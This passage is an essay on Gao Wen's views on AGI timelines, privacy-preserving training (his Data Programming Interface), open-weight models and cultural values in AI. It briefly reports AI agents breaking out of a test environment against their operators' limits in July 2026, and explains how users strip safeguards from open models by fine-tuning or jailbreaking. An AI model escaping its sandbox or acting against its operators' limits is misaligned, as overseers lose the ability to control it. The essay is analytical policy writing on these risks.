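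A simple formula separates the two kinds of disagreement. The chance of a catastrophe from AGI by 2035, say, is

P(AGI by 2035) × P(catastrophe by 2035, if AGI has arrived).

Suppose one scientist sees a 10 percent chance that AGI will arrive within a given period and a 50 percent chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, while another puts these chances at 50 and 10 percent. Both arrive at a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, though they disagree about when AGI will come and how dangerous it is. Gao's remark at WAIC was about when AGI will come, while the warnings of extinction are about how dangerous it would be.

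Even if AGI is far off, safety work may need to start soon, because it could take a long time. If AGI arrives in year *A* and researchers need *L* years to make it safe, they must start by year *A* − *L*. If AGI arrives in 2045 and the research takes 15 years, they could wait until 2030. If it takes 25 years, they should have started in 2020, four years before Gao's talk. Yao's demand for foundational theory suggests a long *L*, since nobody knows how soon mathematicians could prove such systems safe.

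Huang shows that someone can hold both views. Although he expected AGI only around 2045, he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing models larger than GPT-4. He later said it was better to respond to AI's risks by speeding up work on defences than by slowing its capabilities, which is still an argument for starting early.

### The view from 2026

AI agents have become much more capable since the Shanghai talk. They can write and run software with little supervision, often complete jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and work together in large teams.

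People can lose control of such agents even if the agents are not AGI, as when OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026. An agent only has to be good at getting past its particular limits. If the barrier is software, skill with software may be enough, even if the agent could not run a household or judge a person's mood.

Zhang Bo had made a similar point in 2022. He said that people once expected to lose control of robots only when the machines became nearly as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks in general are hard to control. The 2026 incident fits a stronger claim, that an agent has acted against its operators' limits.

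Serious misuse is also possible before AGI. Yao, Bengio and other scientists met in London in April 2026 and issued a joint warning about attacks that use AI. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤*, reports that they said groups with limited technical ability could, on current trends, gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They saw this as an unprecedented risk to critical infrastructure and national security.

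None of this settles when AGI in Gao's sense will arrive. Breaking out of a test environment shows that an agent can find and exploit software weaknesses, but not that it is conscious or has values of its own. If AGI need only be general, today's models are much closer to it than those of 2024, and "distant" already looks like a poor forecast. If it must also be conscious, as in the 2021 paper, progress is much harder to judge, because scientists have no agreed test for machine consciousness. Gao's forecast would then be hard to disprove, but also of little use for deciding when safeguards must be ready.

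For that decision, *A* in the calculation above should be the year when agents can cause serious damage outside human control, whether or not they count as AGI. That year could come well before 2045.

Sheehan's clause from August 2024 is the latest known evidence of how distant Gao thought general AI was. It predates most of these advances, and Gao may have changed his mind since.

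## Data protection, open models and cultural values in his other talks

Gao's other recorded talks deal with more immediate problems than AGI, such as how to train models on private data without leaking it and whether to publish the finished models.

Gao set out his data-protection method in the AI for Good slides. The United Nations site lists them under December 2020, but they include test results from June 2021, so he gave the talk in that month or later.

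On 20 May 2024 he gave a seminar in Hong Kong about Mind, a newer large model from his laboratory, and on 26 May 2025 he spoke about AI and culture. At the Pujiang Innovation Forum on 13 September 2026, he spoke about research policy. According to 孙 and 郑, he called for more flexible funding, closer links between laboratories and factories, and a national AI platform for science with automated experiments. Their report mentions no AI risks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a recap of that year's WAIC, does not list him as a speaker. A dated record of any talk at Beijing's Zhongguancun Forum is also hard to find.

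### Moving the program instead of the data

Hospitals, banks, police forces and city governments hold data that would be valuable for training, but they cannot simply hand it over. To solve this, Gao proposed a "Data Programming Interface" (DPI), with the motto 数据不动程序动, "the data stays put and the program moves".

Without such a system, a hospital that wants researchers to train a model on its records might send them a copy, and could then do little to stop them from losing or reusing it. Under DPI, the hospital puts the records on a trusted computing platform, and the researchers send their training program there but can't see the records. The platform releases only general results, such as the model's parameters.

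Despite the motto, the data still has to travel from its owner to the platform. Gao says it can be stored there as "bare data" (裸数据), in its raw form. Federated learning, a common alternative, avoids this transfer by having each owner, such as a hospital, train the model on its own computers and share only the resulting updates. Gao's method is simpler because the program can work on all the data in one place, but every owner has to trust the host. He proposed that city governments deposit their data with Peng Cheng Cloud Brain, his own laboratory's system. His diagram also shows a data node for each city, so the cities might store some of the data themselves.

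Suppose two hospitals want a shared model that finds lung tumours in scans, and a university team is writing the training program. The method would work roughly like this:

1. Each hospital classifies its scans by sensitivity and deposits them on the platform.
2. The platform gives the team artificial scans that resemble the real ones but show no actual patient. The team debugs its program on these and judges whether the real scans are worth using.
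3. The hospitals decide remotely whether to let the team use their data. Permission covers only the production of a model, and the hospitals keep ownership of the scans.
4. The program enters through a gatekeeper (网闸), a device that transfers files between separate networks. It then trains the model on both hospitals' scans inside a sandbox.
5. The team declares which results it wants to take away. An auditor checks them, and only approved results leave.

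The audit is probably the hardest step. A model with 100 million parameters of two bytes each takes up 200 megabytes, enough space for 100,000 patient records of two kilobytes each. A program written to steal data could hide records among the parameters, and the auditor would see only a long list of numbers. Gao lists this as a risk but doesn't explain how an auditor would detect the hidden records. Even a program with no such purpose can leak data, because neural networks sometimes memorise training examples.

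A stricter system would limit how much any one patient could affect the model. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise during training. In its simplest form, it guarantees that for any set *S* of possible models,

P(model in *S* | patient included) ≤ e^ε × P(model in *S* | patient left out).

If ε is 0.1, including a patient's data can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.105. A smaller ε protects patients better but usually makes the model less accurate. Gao sets no such limit in his slides.

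### What the method protects

DPI mainly reduces the risk that people who use data will leak or steal it. The university team never receives a copy of the scans, so it cannot lose or sell them. However, the platform becomes a more attractive target because it holds raw data from many owners. Gao acknowledges that insiders might steal data, and his plan includes measures to stop them.

The method could also make the model more reliable. Two hospitals probably have different scanners and patients, so the model would learn from a wider range of conditions. But the developers can't inspect the real scans, so they might not notice if one hospital had labelled hundreds of them wrongly.

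DPI does nothing to prevent misuse of the finished model. An insurer could secretly run the tumour detector on applicants' scans and turn down anyone it flagged. DPI also doesn't prevent loss of control, which depends on what a system can do and how well its operators can restrain it, not on whether its training data leaked.

### Gao's case for open models

In the AI for Good slides, Gao wrote that models "must" be open source (模型必须开源), though the English line below has "should". He meant more than publishing a model's weights (its parameters). He compared Pangu with GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a service, and with CPM, a smaller Chinese model whose developers had released the model but not its data or algorithm. He listed Pangu's model, data and algorithm as open.

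Gao had promoted open source before this talk. He chaired the council of OpenI, a Chinese open-source AI community, and presented a report on open-source principles at its December 2019 meeting, according to Analytics India Magazine. In his slides, he described a three-year OpenI programme that would spend at least 10 million yuan rewarding developers. Volunteers had adapted more than 70 models to MindSpore, Huawei's software for training AI.

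Gao's argument for openness was mainly about development. If a laboratory publishes a large model, a university or small company can build on it without paying to train its own. The work on MindSpore also made Huawei's chips more useful, which helped China build an alternative to foreign technology. Openness can also help safety, because outside researchers can examine a model for flaws, but Gao did not make this argument in the slides.

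He was still promoting openness in 2024. The abstract of his Hong Kong seminar, in PolyU's *Distinguished Seminar Series on DSAI* (2024), describes Mind as China's first "fully autonomous, controllable, safe, open-source" foundation model, with a base version of 200 billion parameters. "Autonomous, controllable" is probably 自主可控 again, which would mean that the model doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, not that people could stop it. "Safe" is probably *anquan*, which can mean either "safe" or "secure". The abstract includes no safety test results.

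### Weights that nobody can recall

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of how governments treat open-weight AI, sets out the main objection to publishing powerful models. Developers can't recall a model once they have released it, and users can get around its safeguards. They can do this by fine-tuning the model (training it further) until it stops refusing harmful requests, or by jailbreaking it (wording a request so that the model fails to refuse it).

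A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a swindler's account and fix a weakness for all its users at once, but it can do neither if the swindler has downloaded the weights.

Gao's two proposals are hard to reconcile here. DPI requires an audit before anything leaves the platform, because a leak is irreversible. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because the publisher can't get the copies back. If the auditor in the hospital example missed patient records hidden in the model and the hospitals then published it, anyone could try to extract the records.

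The objection has become more pressing as open Chinese models have improved. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind in safety. In China, Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Better safeguards against misuse are less reassuring in open models because users can remove them. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

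The Chinese government has so far let developers publish very capable models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. It also notes that open models have benefited China by bringing Chinese technology into workflows around the world.

That policy could change for stronger models. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing recognises the security risks and may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理). This could, for example, let developers publish weaker models freely but restrict the strongest. An action plan released at WAIC in 2025 proposed safety guidelines for open-source communities, though Concordia AI noted that the plan named no government body to carry them out. In October 2026 Concordia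 AI judged that China's new AI export controls would not end open-weight releases.

Gao has no recorded reply to the objection. The objection has limited force against the models he presented, because people can already download newer and almost certainly stronger ones, so withholding Pangu or Mind would hardly hinder a swindler. But Gao wrote that models "must" be open, without an exception for dangerous ones. Releasing a model far more capable than anything already public could create a new danger. Developers can reduce this risk by releasing a model in stages, as GLM-5.3's developers did, to give themselves time to find faults before they publish the weights, but they can't take the weights back afterwards.

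### Cultural values as a guide for AI

On 26 May 2025, Gao told the Forum on Building up China's Cultural Strength that cultural values are a compass for AI's development. *Gao Wen, Academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering* (Li, 2025) reports him as saying that integrating culture into AI could help it advance in a positive way and become a valuable partner in human progress. The brief report includes no technical method for doing this and doesn't specify which values Gao had in mind. The 2021 paper, by contrast, had suggested techniques for teaching AI human values, such as reinforcement learning.

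The abstract of the 2024 seminar is a little more specific, stating that Mind's output "conforms to the Chinese core values", which probably means the party's "core socialist values". Chinese rules issued in 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold these values, and ban content that incites people to subvert the state. Conforming is therefore partly a legal requirement. PolyU gives no details of how the laboratory trained Mind to conform or tested the result.

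To put Gao's aim into practice, developers would first have to decide what the values require in particular cases. A user might ask a chatbot whether to report his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius thought that a son should cover up for his father, but a prosecutor would want him to report the theft. The developers would have to train the model either to give one answer or to explain the conflict, and then test it on cases that were not in its training data.

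A model that gave approved answers to all such questions could still be unsafe in other ways. Its answers about family loyalty would be weak evidence of whether it would write malware or, when acting as an agent, obey an order to stop. If its weights were published, anyone could also retrain it to express different values. Cultural training might still affect how an open model treats ordinary users, but it would do little to stop people determined to misuse it.
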